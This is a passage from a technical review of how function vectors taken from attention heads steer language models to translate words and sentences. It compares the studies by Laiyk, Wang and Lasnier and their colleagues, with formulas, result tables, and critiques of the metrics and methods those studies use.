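Here $u$ is the function vector $v$ scaled to length one, and $h \cdot u$ is the amount of $u$ in the state $h$. The operation removes that amount and leaves the part of $h$ at right angles to $u$ unchanged. For example, if $h$ were (3, 4) and $u$ were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4).

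The correct translations then fell in the ranking, again in all the target languages and mostly when the removal was in the middle layers. To check that the removal had not simply damaged the model, Laiyk and colleagues tested it on 11 general benchmarks, including reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and school-level science. They describe the changes in accuracy as within one to two percentage points. Most scores did not change, though the largest change in their table is slightly bigger than that range, a drop from 73% to 70% for Gemma-2-2B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

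The removal therefore harms translation more than general ability, but the two measures are not equally sensitive. A token can fall hundreds of places in a ranking of the whole vocabulary without affecting a multiple-choice test, which compares only a few options. Measuring translation accuracy before and after the removal would have made the comparison fairer.

Laiyk and colleagues extracted the vectors from base models, but the vectors also worked, more weakly, in the instruction-tuned versions of those models. This fits another finding of Zhang and colleagues, that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on translations changed the important heads little. Further pretraining on a billion tokens of text changed those heads much more.

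### How neutral the vector is

Laiyk and colleagues call the vectors language-agnostic, meaning that they encode the task of translating without tying it to one language. Other evidence suggests that the vectors do encode some information about the target language. In the free-text experiments of Todd and colleagues, GPT-J wrote French words with the English-French vector and fragments of Spanish with the English-Spanish one, a difference that completely language-neutral vectors could not have produced.

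*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) has stronger evidence. Using prompts with translation demonstrations, it tests function-vector heads and a second kind, concept induction heads, that carries the meaning of a word. When the researchers copied the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one, the model gave the same word in English instead of Russian. When they copied the outputs of concept induction heads from a Spanish-Italian prompt about "child" into a Japanese-Chinese one, the model gave the Chinese word for "child". In this experiment, the function-vector heads determine the language but not the meaning, which seems to be the opposite of what Laiyk and colleagues report.

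The two results conflict less than they appear to. Rank changes show that languages other than French also gain from an English-French vector, but not whether French gains more. The settings also differ. In a German-Russian prompt, the model is already translating, so only the target language has to change, and copying the heads' outputs replaces the signal for Russian with one for English. On a prompt without demonstrations, the model is not yet translating. Adding the vector may provide a strong signal to translate, but a signal for French that is too weak to suppress other languages.

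How the heads are selected probably contributes, since shuffling the demonstrations tends to leave out heads that carry only the output language. Lasnier and colleagues study whole sentences and find separate sets of heads for the target language and the meaning.

A vector that transfers across languages may not transfer across prompt formats. Xue and colleagues report that emotion-detection vectors from one language help in others, so transfer across languages is not limited to translation. But Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same concept are nearly orthogonal when they come from different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. They also found heads whose outputs are more stable across formats, but these are mostly different from the heads that drive the task. Going from single words to sentences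 also changes the format. This change may be milder, since the model writes out the answer in both cases, but it is not safe to assume that the vector from word pairs is close to the one sentence pairs would give.

### Why a sentence needs one language

A vector that promotes many languages at once does little harm when the output is a single word. If the model translates "spoon" as "cuchara" instead of "cuillère", the word is in the wrong language but is still a correct translation. But all the words in a sentence have to be in the same language.

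A language model turns each token's score into a probability by taking an exponential and dividing by the total. Suppose the scores of "Les" and "Los" are $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a perfectly neutral vector adds the same amount $b$ to both. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{Les})}{P(\text{Los})} = \frac{e^{s_1 + b}}{e^{s_2 + b}} = e^{s_1 - s_2}$$

and $b$ drops out. If the probabilities were 0.1% and 0.2% without the vector, they might become 15% and 30% with it, but "Los" would still be twice as likely as "Les". The vector makes a translation likely and leaves the choice of language to whatever slight preference the model already had. That preference could vary from one sentence to the next.

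After the first token, the text already written narrows the choice of language, but not always immediately. "La" can begin a sentence in French, Spanish or Italian, so the model could still continue with "voiture" or "macchina". Closely related languages stay ambiguous for longer. "Carros verdes" means "green cars" in Portuguese and in the Spanish of much of Latin America, so a model that has written it could continue in either language if nothing earlier has determined which one. French and Japanese are easy to tell apart because they use different scripts.

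Inserting the vector again at every token does not solve this problem, because a neutral vector pushes equally towards French and Spanish each time. Only the text and the model's own tendencies keep the sentence in one language, whereas a vector for French would push the model back towards French after a stray Spanish word. If the neutral vector also promotes English words with the right meaning, as in the examples from Gemma, the model may copy parts of the source.

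### The sentence test

The first version of the paper by Laiyk and colleagues includes an experiment that applies word-pair vectors to sentences. They took 150 English sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of sentences with human translations into about 200 languages, and had the model continue from each one. They added a word-pair vector at every position of the input, including the source words, and then at each newly generated position.

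They had OpenAI's GPT-4o identify the language of each output, then used the FLORES-200 translation in that language as the reference for BLEU and XCOMET. A Spanish output was therefore scored against the Spanish reference even if the vector came from English-French pairs. They compared two unnamed vector conditions with an ordinary instruction to translate, and showed the results for Llama-3.2-3B as distributions over sentences.

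XCOMET scores cluster near the top of the scale in all three conditions, most strongly with the instruction. Scores in both vector conditions are more spread out, and more of them are low. The vectors also score lower than the instruction on BLEU. Laiyk and colleagues conclude that the vectors generalize only partially from words to sentences.

The revised version of the paper does not contain this experiment, and lists sentence-level translation as something that remains untested.

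Taken at face value, the experiment shows that a vector made only from word pairs can make a small model write whole sentences that keep much of the source's meaning. This would be a stronger result than the garbled French that GPT-J produced for the passage about "knight", and it would be based on 150 sentences instead of a few chosen ones. It would also fit the idea that the vector selects an ability, since word pairs contain no grammar.

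How far to trust this depends largely on how Laiyk and colleagues handled outputs in English. FLORES-200 contains the English sentences too, so if they treated English like any other detected language, a model that merely repeated its input would have matched the reference word for word and scored 100 on BLEU. They may well have excluded such outputs, but they don't say, and they don't report how many outputs were in each language. The high XCOMET scores could therefore come from good translations, from copies or close paraphrases of the English input, or from a mixture.

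Sentences that mix languages are also hard to score. GPT-4o has to assign each output one language, so a sentence that starts in Spanish and ends in Portuguese is compared with a reference in only one of them. BLEU would heavily penalize the half in the other language. XCOMET might penalize it less because the meaning is intact, even though no reader would accept the sentence. Mixing languages is the failure one would most expect from a neutral vector, but the reported scores don't distinguish it from an ordinary bad translation.

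The comparison with the instruction is also uneven. When the language is left open, the model may drift towards whichever language it writes best, or whichever is easiest for a given sentence, while an instruction that names a language fixes the choice. BLEU scores are not comparable between languages, since a language with many word endings offers more ways to miss a match. The gap between the vectors and the instruction therefore partly reflects which languages the outputs were in, and could be larger or smaller if the language were held constant.

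Laiyk and colleagues wanted to know whether the vector promotes translation in general, so it was reasonable to leave the target language open. But this means the experiment can't show whether anyone could use the vector to get a French sentence. A fluent Spanish translation would score high yet fail that purpose, and this should happen more often the more language-neutral the vector is.

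## Vectors taken from sentence pairs: wrong-language output and repetition

Vectors from word pairs mostly don't determine which language the model writes in, at least in small models. Vectors from whole sentence pairs might work better. Wang and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B in 2024, in an early direct attempt to apply Todd and colleagues' method to sentence translation. Their vector made the model write in the right language far more often, but in most cases overall output quality stayed the same or fell.

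### Building the vector

Wang and colleagues translated between English and German and between English and Chinese, in both directions, using sentences from WMT, a yearly machine translation competition. They used the 2022 data to find the important heads and the 2023 data for testing, with 549 to 2,074 source sentences per direction.

Each prompt gave the source sentence after the label "English:" and ended with a label such as "German:" for the model to continue. Even without demonstrations, these labels name both languages and indicate that the task is translation. This vector therefore only had to improve on the prompt, while most of the vectors discussed so far had to supply the whole task.

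To find the heads, Wang and colleagues restored one head at a time in shuffled prompts with ten demonstrations, as Todd and colleagues had done. But instead of the probability of the first answer token, they used that of the whole reference translation $y$:

$$\mathrm{CIE} = p(y \mid \tilde{p},\, a := \bar{a}) - p(y \mid \tilde{p}), \qquad p(y \mid \cdot) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} p(y_t \mid \cdot,\, y_{<t})$$

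As before, $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt and $a := \bar{a}$ marks the restored head. Computing the product requires teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the reference up to each position and reading off the probability of the next reference token.

They summed the average outputs of the top 32 of 1,024 heads and added the result to the residual stream at layer 11. They don't say whether they added it at the last prompt token or at every token, or whether they scaled it.

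### The two failures

Wang and colleagues measured two kinds of error. The first is output in the wrong language, such as English when the model was asked for Chinese. Machine translation researchers call this off-target translation. Another way to reduce it is to change how the model chooses its tokens, as Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi did in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding* (2024).

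The second error is repetition. An output counted as repetitive if it reached the 400-token limit and some string recurred until the end. The figures therefore exclude milder repetition, such as an output that translates one clause twice and then stops.

Without demonstrations or a vector, the output was in the wrong language 45% of the time for English-German and 33% for English-Chinese, but only 5% for Chinese-English and 2% for German-English. Across six prompt wordings for English-Chinese, the rate ranged from 29% to 99%, and was highest for a plain question asking for the Chinese translation. A single demonstration made wrong-language output rare, so Wang and colleagues studied this error on zero-shot prompts. They studied repetition on prompts with one demonstration, where it affected at most 1.5% of outputs.

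Wrong-language output greatly lowers BLEU. The English-German score was 12.6 over all outputs, 21.9 on those free of both errors, and 1.7 on those in the wrong language. Weighting the last two scores by their shares of the outputs gives 0.55 × 21.9 + 0.45 × 1.7 ≈ 12.8, very close to the overall score. BLEU scores don't generally average this closely.

A vector could therefore raise BLEU by about nine points, or more than 70%, just by making the model write German, without improving any translation that was already in German. To show that a vector also improves translation quality, researchers would have to compare the sentences that come out in the right language both with and without it. Wang and colleagues do not report this comparison. Chinese-English is a better test of quality because correcting errors could add only half a point: the error-free outputs score 17.6 and the full set 17.1.

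### What the vector did

Wang and colleagues report their results as relative changes. For Chinese-English, the vector reduced wrong-language output by 73% and BLEU by 37% on zero-shot prompts, and increased repetition by 483% on prompts with one demonstration. The table converts their results to absolute values, without and with the vector.

| Direction | Wrong language, zero-shot | BLEU, zero-shot | Repetition, one demonstration | BLEU, one demonstration |
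|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English | 4.9% → 1.3% | 17.1 → 10.7 | 0.35% → 2.0% | 18.9 → 14.5 |
| German-English | 2.2% → 0.5% | 35.3 → 23.4 | 0.2% → 1.5% | 36.5 → 24.3 |
| English-Chinese | 32.7% → 9.8% | 16.3 → 19.3 | 1.5% → 3.8% | 27.8 → 23.5 |
| English-German | 45.2% → 3.4% | 12.6 → 12.5 | 1.4% → 8.3% | 25.0 → 15.2 |

The 483% increase looks smaller in absolute terms, since even after it only 2% of the Chinese-English outputs ended in a loop. The fall in BLEU is more serious. For the two directions into English, the vector corrected an error that was already rare and lowered BLEU by 6 to 12 points.

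In zero-shot English-German translation, the vector must have made the German outputs much worse. Only 3.4% of outputs were in the wrong language, so BLEU should have risen to about 21 if nothing else had changed, but it stayed at 12.5.

Repetition explains only part of the drop in score. With one demonstration and no vector, repetitive outputs lowered the English-German score by 0.9 points. The vector made such outputs about six times as common. If each still lowered the score by the same amount, they would account for roughly 5 points, or half of the observed loss. For German-English, the same calculation attributes only about a tenth of the loss to repetition. Most of the remaining loss must come from outputs that aren't repetitive.

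COMET sometimes fell much less than BLEU. For Chinese-English on zero-shot prompts, COMET went from 0.722 to 0.709, while BLEU fell by more than a third. The vector may have led the model to paraphrase more freely or to add text after an adequate translation, both of which BLEU penalizes heavily. But for English-German with one demonstration, COMET also fell sharply, from 0.728 to 0.649, so changes in wording alone don't explain the drop there.

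In Llama-2-13B, the same kind of vector had little effect. Wrong-language output in English-German rose from 14.7% to 15.8%, and BLEU stayed at 23.6. The two Chinese columns in the paper's table for this model appear to be swapped, so the German results are safer to use.

### Keeping only the shared heads

Wang and colleagues suspected that many of the 32 heads had little to do with translation itself. They took the top 100 heads for each of the four directions and kept the 12 that appeared in all four lists, most of which were in the middle layers. If the lists were unrelated, fewer than one head would appear in all four on average. Laiyk and colleagues later found a similar overlap for vectors from word pairs.

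The refined vector has two versions. The first is the sum of the 12 heads' average outputs, added at one layer as before. The second divides that sum into 12 equal parts and adds one part to each head's output. The table shows BLEU on zero-shot prompts. Its last column gives the score with one demonstration and no vector.

| Direction | No vector | 32 heads | 12 shared heads | 12 shared heads, spread out | One demonstration |
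|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English | 17.1 | 10.7 | 13.6 | 14.7 | 18.9 |
| German-English | 35.3 | 23.4 | 33.6 | 35.2 | 36.5 |
| English-Chinese | 16.3 | 19.3 | 19.5 | 20.4 | 27.8 |
| English-German | 12.6 | 12.5 | 19.4 | 22.3 | 25.0 |

The spread-out version removed much of the damage and kept most of the improvement in language. Wrong-language output was 6.3% for English-German and 9.8% for English-Chinese. The larger model also improved, with English-German BLEU rising from 23.6 to 26.6 and wrong-language output falling to 2.7%.

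The paper's headline result is a 77% increase in BLEU for English-German. (The main text prints this figure in a table labelled Chinese-English, but the appendix shows that it belongs to English-German.) Most of the gain comes from getting the model to write in German. With 6.3% of outputs in the wrong language, the earlier estimate predicts a BLEU of about 20.6, compared with the observed 22.3, so the change of language accounts for about 8 of the 9.7 points gained. The rest could reflect better translations, or the sentences that first came out in the wrong language could have been easier to translate.

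Lasnier and colleagues later wrote that these vectors "do not improve translation quality". This is too strong for overall scores, because the refined vector clearly raised BLEU and COMET for both directions out of English. It is closer to the truth for translations already in the right language, which show little sign of improvement. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the gains "limited or inconsistent", which fits the results better.

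The refined vector also scored lower than a single demonstration in every translation direction, even though it was built from prompts with ten demonstrations. It therefore supports the claim that a vector can steer a long output into the right language, but not that a vector can match the translation quality achieved with demonstrations.

Wang and colleagues tested the refined vector only on zero-shot prompts and didn't report how often it caused repetition. To reduce repetition, they instead set a few neurons to zero, which lowered the rate in English-German from 1.4% to 1.0% and hardly affected BLEU. They didn't report combining the two methods, so it is unclear whether zeroing these neurons would prevent the loops that the vector causes.

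The timing figures suggest that the refined vector made outputs longer. On 1,000 Chinese-English sentences, the unmodified model took 0.037 seconds per token and 1.62 seconds per sentence, which implies about 44 tokens per sentence. With the vector, it took 0.042 and 2.22 seconds, which implies about 53 tokens. This estimate is indirect, but outputs a fifth longer would help explain why BLEU fell by 14% in this direction while COMET barely changed.

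### Why sentence probability is a fragile score

Scoring heads on the whole reference avoids ranking them by the first word alone, but multiplying the token probabilities can give a head a tiny score even when it helps with every token. Suppose a reference has 20 tokens and restoring a head raises the probability of each from 0.6 to 0.7. The product rises only from $0.6^{20} \approx 0.00004$ to $0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008$, so the head's score on this sentence is less than 0.001.

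With a reference of five tokens, the same improvement raises the product from 0.078 to 0.168, a gain of 0.09. One such sentence therefore affects the average score over many prompts more than a hundred of the longer ones do. As a result, the ranking can depend mostly on a few short or predictable sentences, even though its purpose is to find heads that matter for long ones.

The algebra shows where the imbalance comes from. Let $P$ be the probability of the reference before the head is restored, and let $\Delta$ be the total change in the log-probabilities of its tokens. Then

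$$\mathrm{CIE} = P e^{\Delta} - P = P\,(e^{\Delta} - 1)$$

Only $\Delta$ measures the head's effect. The factor $P$ depends on the sentence, and a single word can make it tiny. If the model puts most of the probability on a synonym and gives one reference token only 0.001, the score is close to zero however much the head helps with the other 19 tokens.

Using $\Delta$ itself would remove this factor. In the example, $\Delta$ is 3.08 for the long sentence and 0.77 for the short one. Dividing by the number of tokens gives 0.154 for both. Wang and colleagues' formula doesn't take the logarithm or divide by the number of tokens. Lasnier and colleagues use log-probability, but only at one informative position in each sentence.

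Raw probability can mislead even for a single token. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends measures that are linear in the model's token scores for exploratory work, because a modest change in score can cause a sudden jump in probability. In experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that measuring probability instead of a difference in token scores changed which positions looked most important. Multiplying 20 or more token probabilities makes this sensitivity worse.

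Another limitation of teacher forcing is that the model is always given a correct partial translation, so the score does not measure how it continues after its own mistakes. A head could raise the probability of the reference and still make the model more likely to get stuck repeating itself when it generates text without the reference.

Even so, the ranking found some of the right heads. Lasnier and colleagues analysed the same model with their own method, and their top five heads for preserving meaning in English-Chinese translation included three of Wang and colleagues' top five. The fragile score probably distorted the ranking more further down the list, where the differences between heads are small. Keeping only heads that rank high in all four directions would remove many that made one list because of a few unusual sentences. This may be why the refinement worked, though Wang and colleagues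 didn't test other ways of scoring.

### What caused the damage

Wang and colleagues tested two possible causes, the choice of heads and adding everything at one layer. Changing the heads accounts for most of the recovery in BLEU, and spreading the vector across layers added 1 to 3 points. But a sum of 12 heads is probably shorter than a sum of 32, so the improvement could partly come from adding a shorter vector. Results from the larger model are some evidence against this explanation. In that model, the original vector did almost nothing for English-German, while the sum of the shared heads, added at one layer, reduced wrong-language output by 78%. If the original vector had only been too strong, a weaker one should not have had a larger effect.

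They did not report a test of strength by itself. Experiments with other kinds of vectors show that too much strength can cause repetition. In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), vectors that steered summaries towards a property such as a certain sentiment first made the model invent facts, and at greater strengths made it repeat words associated with that property. Larger models were less affected.

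To separate strength from the choice of heads, researchers could scale both vectors to the same length. Laiyk and colleagues use a suitable formula for their word-pair vectors:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\lVert h_\ell \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The inserted vector's length is always $\alpha$ times that of the residual stream, regardless of how many heads went into it. So if the 32-head vector still damaged the output more than the 12-head vector at the same $\alpha$, the extra heads would be the cause.

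The insertion schedule is another untested possible cause, and it is hard to judge how likely it is without knowing which schedule Wang and colleagues used. Adding a vector at every token could plausibly cause loops. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that when interventions accumulate over many tokens, the model's states can drift out of their normal range and the text becomes less fluent and more repetitive. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Brumley and colleagues that in-context vectors reduced fluency when applied over multiple steps. If Wang and colleagues inserted the vector only once, this explanation would be much weaker. Running the same vector on both schedules would show whether the schedule is responsible.

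The last candidate explanation is that one vector encodes both the target language and the requirement to preserve meaning. Changing the vector's strength then affects both, even if the model needs strong steering towards German and only weak steering towards translation. Wang and colleagues' method for finding heads makes this mixture hard to control, because shuffling tends to exclude heads that carry only the output language, but the selected heads may still carry some information about German.

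The vector may have reduced wrong-language output without carrying much information about the target language. The prompt already ended in "German:", so a stronger signal to translate could have been enough to make the model act on that label. Mixing the two signals can't explain all of the damage, because the refined vector also mixes them and does far less harm. To measure the effect of mixing, researchers would have to extract the two signals separately and vary the strength of each.

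## Separate vectors for the target language and for the meaning

*Translation Heads* (Lasnier et al., ICML 2026) extracts separate vectors for the target language and for the meaning. It assumes that translating a sentence involves both writing in the target language and preserving the meaning of the source. Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible for each job, built a set of vectors from each group of heads, and inserted both sets into a prompt containing only a source sentence in a question-and-answer layout. The resulting translations were about as good as those the model wrote when instructed to translate. This is the best evidence so far that vectors can carry over to whole sentences.

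The study covers eleven base models, which were trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Five are Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and the others are smaller Qwen3 and Llama models. The 20 translation directions run from English into ten languages and back: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof. The study uses 997 sentences from FLORES-200 to find heads and build vectors, and a separate 1,012 for testing. Most of the detailed results are for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. Lasnier and colleagues also located the heads in the 27-billion version, using only English-French in both directions, but they report insertion results only for models up to 12 billion parameters.

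### Two corrupted prompts

A clean prompt has five demonstrations and a new sentence, with no instruction. Each of the two corrupted versions removes the information needed for one job and leaves the other intact. Here is how one demonstration might look for translation into French:

| Prompt | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | It is raining. | Il pleut. |
| Mixed languages | It is raining. | Está lloviendo. |
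| Unrelated sentences | It is raining. | Le musée ferme à midi. |

In the mixed version, every answer is a correct translation into a language other than French, such as Spanish, Japanese or Hindi, so the prompt demonstrates translation without showing that the output should be French. In the version with unrelated sentences, every answer is a French sentence that doesn't translate its question, such as "Le musée ferme à midi" ("The museum closes at noon").

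The next step is activation patching, as in the earlier studies. If restoring a head's normal output corrects the model's output on the mixed prompt, the head carries information about the target language, and Lasnier and colleagues call it a language head. If it corrects the output on the prompt with unrelated sentences, they call it a translation head. The mixed prompt can therefore reveal the heads that shuffled demonstrations tend to miss.

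### Where in the sentence to measure

Patching needs a token whose probability the researcher can track, which brings back the token position problem. Lasnier and colleagues solve it by looking for the place where the corruption matters most. They use teacher forcing with the reference translation $y$, once after the clean prompt $c$ and once after the corrupted prompt $\tilde{c}$. At each position they compare the two sets of next-token probabilities with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and choose the position where it is largest:

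$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid c, y_{<i}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \tilde{c}, y_{<i})\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

This example reuses "Les voitures vertes étaient garées dehors", with invented probabilities for the first three tokens. Grouping all other tokens into a single alternative keeps the divergence sums short.

| Next reference token | Clean | Unrelated sentences | Divergence | Mixed languages | Divergence |
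|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Les | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.27 |
| voitures | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.91 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| vertes | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

For "voitures" and unrelated sentences, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.95) ≈ 1.91, the largest value in its column, so the search for translation heads would use this position. "Les" is a common way to start a French sentence whatever the English says, so it gives little information about meaning. The search for language heads would use the first position, because once "Les" is in the text, the model continues in French even with the mixed prompt, and the two distributions nearly agree.

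The score of a head is then the change in the log-probability of that one token when its average output from clean prompts replaces its output in the corrupted prompt:

$$\Delta_{\ell j} = \log p(y_{i^*} \mid \tilde{c}, y_{<i^*}, a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}_{\ell j}) - \log p(y_{i^*} \mid \tilde{c}, y_{<i^*})$$

A head that raised the probability of "voitures" from 0.05 to 0.10 would score log 2 ≈ 0.69. The logarithm makes hard sentences count as much as easy ones, unlike in Wang and colleagues' score.

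To insert the vectors, Lasnier and colleagues take each selected head's average output and add it to the residual stream at that head's own layer, for every generated token:

$$h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \alpha \sum_{j \in \mathcal{S}_\ell} \bar{a}_{\ell j}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}_\ell$ is the set of selected heads in layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ is a strength factor, which is 1 unless stated otherwise. The averages come from the chosen positions $i^*$. At least for translation heads, many of these positions are probably mid-sentence, which should make repeated insertion less likely to keep pushing the model to restart its answer.

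### A few heads of each kind

Only five to ten heads clearly stood out, which is under 1% of the total in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. (The paper puts that total at 1,024, which can't be right for a model with 48 layers that each have the same number of heads, but the share is still small.) The same heads recurred across translation directions. In the smallest models, more heads were involved, and restoring some of them made the correct token less likely.

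The language heads and the translation heads were mostly different. Lasnier and colleagues compare the top 5% of each kind with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. It was 0.13 in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and typically below 0.2 in the other models. Since the two sets are the same size, an index of 0.13 means they share about 23% of their heads. Two random sets would share about 5%, so the overlap is small but well above chance. Some heads seem to contribute to both jobs, or to something that both jobs need.

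This split also helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about which heads matter, since the kind of head a study finds depends largely on what it changes in the prompt. Using Llama-2-7B, Zhang and colleagues removed the name of the target language from a word-translation prompt, and most of their top five heads were language heads. (Lasnier and colleagues count four, but they also describe one of these, in layer 30, as having almost no effect.) Wang and colleagues shuffled the demonstrations, and their top heads overlap with the translation heads instead.

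Other methods also find specialized heads. *Focusing on Language*, a study of three models including Llama-3.2-3B, uses a single forward and backward pass to identify heads specific to one language. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) examined 56 translation directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B and found that the heads relevant to translation are shared across language pairs, with Hebrew and Hindi diverging the most. But disabling the ten heads that helped translation most also weakened both models' preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences in all eight languages tested. So at least some "translation" heads probably also have a more general role in processing language.

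### Translating without an instruction

In the main test, the prompt gave the source sentence after "Q:" and ended with "A:", without naming the task or a language. Lasnier and colleagues varied the shares of language heads and translation heads independently. They compared the output with that of an instructed prompt, which began "Translate from", named the two languages and contained no demonstrations.

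In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, inserting vectors from 1% of the heads of each kind matched or beat the instruction. Translations out of English averaged 34.9 BLEU and 4.7 MetricX. With five demonstrations and no vectors, the same model averaged 37.5 BLEU and 4.1 MetricX. Those averages include translation into English, which is usually easier, so the gap for translation out of English alone is probably smaller than 2.6 BLEU.

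The comparison with the instruction depended on model size. The scores in the table are from five demonstrations without vectors, to show how well each model can translate.

| Gemma 3 model | BLEU, five demonstrations | MetricX, five demonstrations | Vectors compared with an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 12.2 | 13.6 | Much better |
| 1B | 24.6 | 7.3 | Competitive, especially into English |
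| 4B | 33.2 | 4.8 | Competitive, especially into English |
| 12B | 37.5 | 4.1 | Equal or better with 1% of each kind |

In the smallest model, the vectors have a large advantage over the instruction mainly because the instruction works poorly. This base model, with 270 million parameters, can hardly follow instructions, and it translates poorly even with demonstrations. The 12-billion-parameter model is a better test because it translates well.

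Gemma writes Wolof poorly under any prompt, and restoring a head had less effect on the correct token in translation from or into Wolof than in the other directions, although largely the same heads stood out. In the Qwen3 models, which write Swahili poorly, hardly any head stood out for English-Swahili. This is what one would expect if the vectors only select an ability the model already has, and so can't make it write a language it can barely write otherwise.

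The BLEU scores also imply that either the model usually stopped at the end of the sentence or Lasnier and colleagues trimmed its outputs before scoring them. The output limit was 100 tokens, and a typical translation takes perhaps 30. If untrimmed outputs had regularly run to the limit, most of their words would have had no match in the reference, and BLEU could not have come so close to the score with demonstrations.

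### One set at a time

Average scores were much lower with only one set of vectors. The five English-French examples that Lasnier and colleagues print show what goes wrong and that the failure isn't total.

| Source sentence | Translation heads only | Language heads only |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's naval blockade of Germany | Correct, in French | "Vrai" |
| A pledge to cut carbon dioxide emissions | Correct, but in Chinese | Correct, in French |
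| No figure given for the cuts | Correct, but in Chinese | Correct, in French |
| India's measures against an outbreak | Correct, but in Spanish | Correct, in French |
| Simon's work before *The Simpsons* | Roughly correct, in French | "Vrai" |

With only the translation heads, the model translated every sentence, but into an unpredictable language. The word-pair vectors that Laiyk and colleagues studied similarly make the right word more likely in ten languages at once. This is probably because their method for choosing heads relies on shuffled answers, which favours translation heads.

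With language heads only, all five answers were in French, and three were good translations. The other two were "Vrai", which means "True". A statement after "Q:" looks like a true-or-false question, and the model seems to have answered it as one. The language vectors set the output language, but the prompt did not specify the task. The model may have produced translations anyway because, in the text that models learn from, a French sentence that follows an English one is most often its translation.

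The printed outputs from translation heads alone each stay in one language throughout, apart from a film or programme title. This is also evidence against the reasonable worry that language-neutral vectors would produce sentences in a mixture of languages, though five chosen examples can't show how often this holds.

### Disabling the heads

Inserting the vectors is enough to make the model translate. To test whether the model also needs these heads, Lasnier and colleagues gave it the instructed prompt and set the heads' outputs to zero. Disabling 1% of them substantially lowered translation quality in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, while disabling the same number of random heads lowered it far less.

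The damage depended on the direction:

| Direction | Language heads disabled | Translation heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Out of English | Quality collapses; the model no longer keeps to the target language | Quality declines gradually |
| Into English | Quality declines gradually; the output stays in English | Quality drops sharply; the output stays in English |

Lasnier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to training data that is mostly English. The model writes English by default, so it needs the language heads only for other languages. The patching scores are consistent with this, since restoring a language head made less difference when the target was English.

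Without its language heads, the model switched languages mid-sentence. One output, "réduire les émissions de dióxido de carbono per unit of GDP", begins in French, switches to Spanish and ends in English. Another starts with "Il y a des milliers d'années, un homme appelé Aristarchus" and continues in English right after the name, where a switch is easiest.

These mixtures differ from the outputs with translation vectors only, which were each in a single wrong language. This is probably because the model's own language heads were still active in the insertion experiment. They could detect the language of the first few words and maintain it, which they can't do once their outputs are set to zero. If so, language heads contribute throughout a sentence, not only at its first token. This fits the failures of GPT-J, which sometimes went back to English after producing a single French word.

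Disabling translation heads had milder effects in the printed examples. The model wrote fluent French but sometimes left things out, such as "he added" after a quotation about diabetic mice. It also reduced two sentences about the scientific method to one about science and the world. Across the whole test set, Lasnier and colleagues also saw many outputs that repeated the source sentence.

The heads were identified from prompts with demonstrations, yet disabling them damaged translation when the prompt used an instruction. This is a little surprising, because Davidson and colleagues found that function vectors from instructions and from demonstrations use mostly different heads. They did find some overlap, and the shared heads may be the important ones for translation. Setting a head's output to zero is also a crude intervention, since the output is rarely zero normally and its absence may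 disrupt later layers. The random heads control for this only in part, because removing a head with a large average output causes more disruption, whatever the head's function.

### What carries over between languages

If the meaning vectors encode only "write something equivalent to the source", they should work for any pair of languages. Lasnier and colleagues tested this by combining the language vectors from one translation direction with the meaning vectors from another, for all 20 directions in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. For example, they could steer the model towards French with language vectors from English-to-French and meaning vectors from Japanese-to-English.

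The scores depended almost entirely on where the language vectors came from. Replacing the meaning vectors with those from another translation direction hardly changed BLEU or MetricX, except in some combinations involving low-resource languages such as Wolof. The meaning vectors for different translation directions were also similar, with cosine similarities generally above 0.9, though these fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some low-resource pairs. This similarity is weaker evidence than the replacement results, because averages from the same head and prompt layout would probably be similar anyway.

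Lasnier and colleagues also applied the model's output step to the vectors. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, the top tokens for the French language vector include "French", "Québec" and "à". For Swahili, they include "Tanzania" and "Kenya", and for Portuguese "Brazilian", "Recife" and "soccer". The language vector seems to encode a broad association with places where people speak the language, together with some of its common words. The meaning vectors show no such pattern. In the 12-billion-parameter model, their top tokens for four of the five directions shown include "Vegetation", "Planting" and "Party", mixed with fragments of Greek, Chinese and Thai. Lasnier and colleagues take the variety of scripts as a sign that these vectors are independent of language. The output step could also just be the wrong tool for reading them, as it was for most of the English-French function vectors in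 GPT-J.

A new target language may therefore need only new language vectors. Researchers could take the meaning vectors from a language pair with plenty of good translations. But the two sets of vectors are not fully independent, because their heads overlap, so that pair's target language might sometimes appear in the output. The average scores don't rule out a small effect of this kind.

### Strength, demonstrations and position

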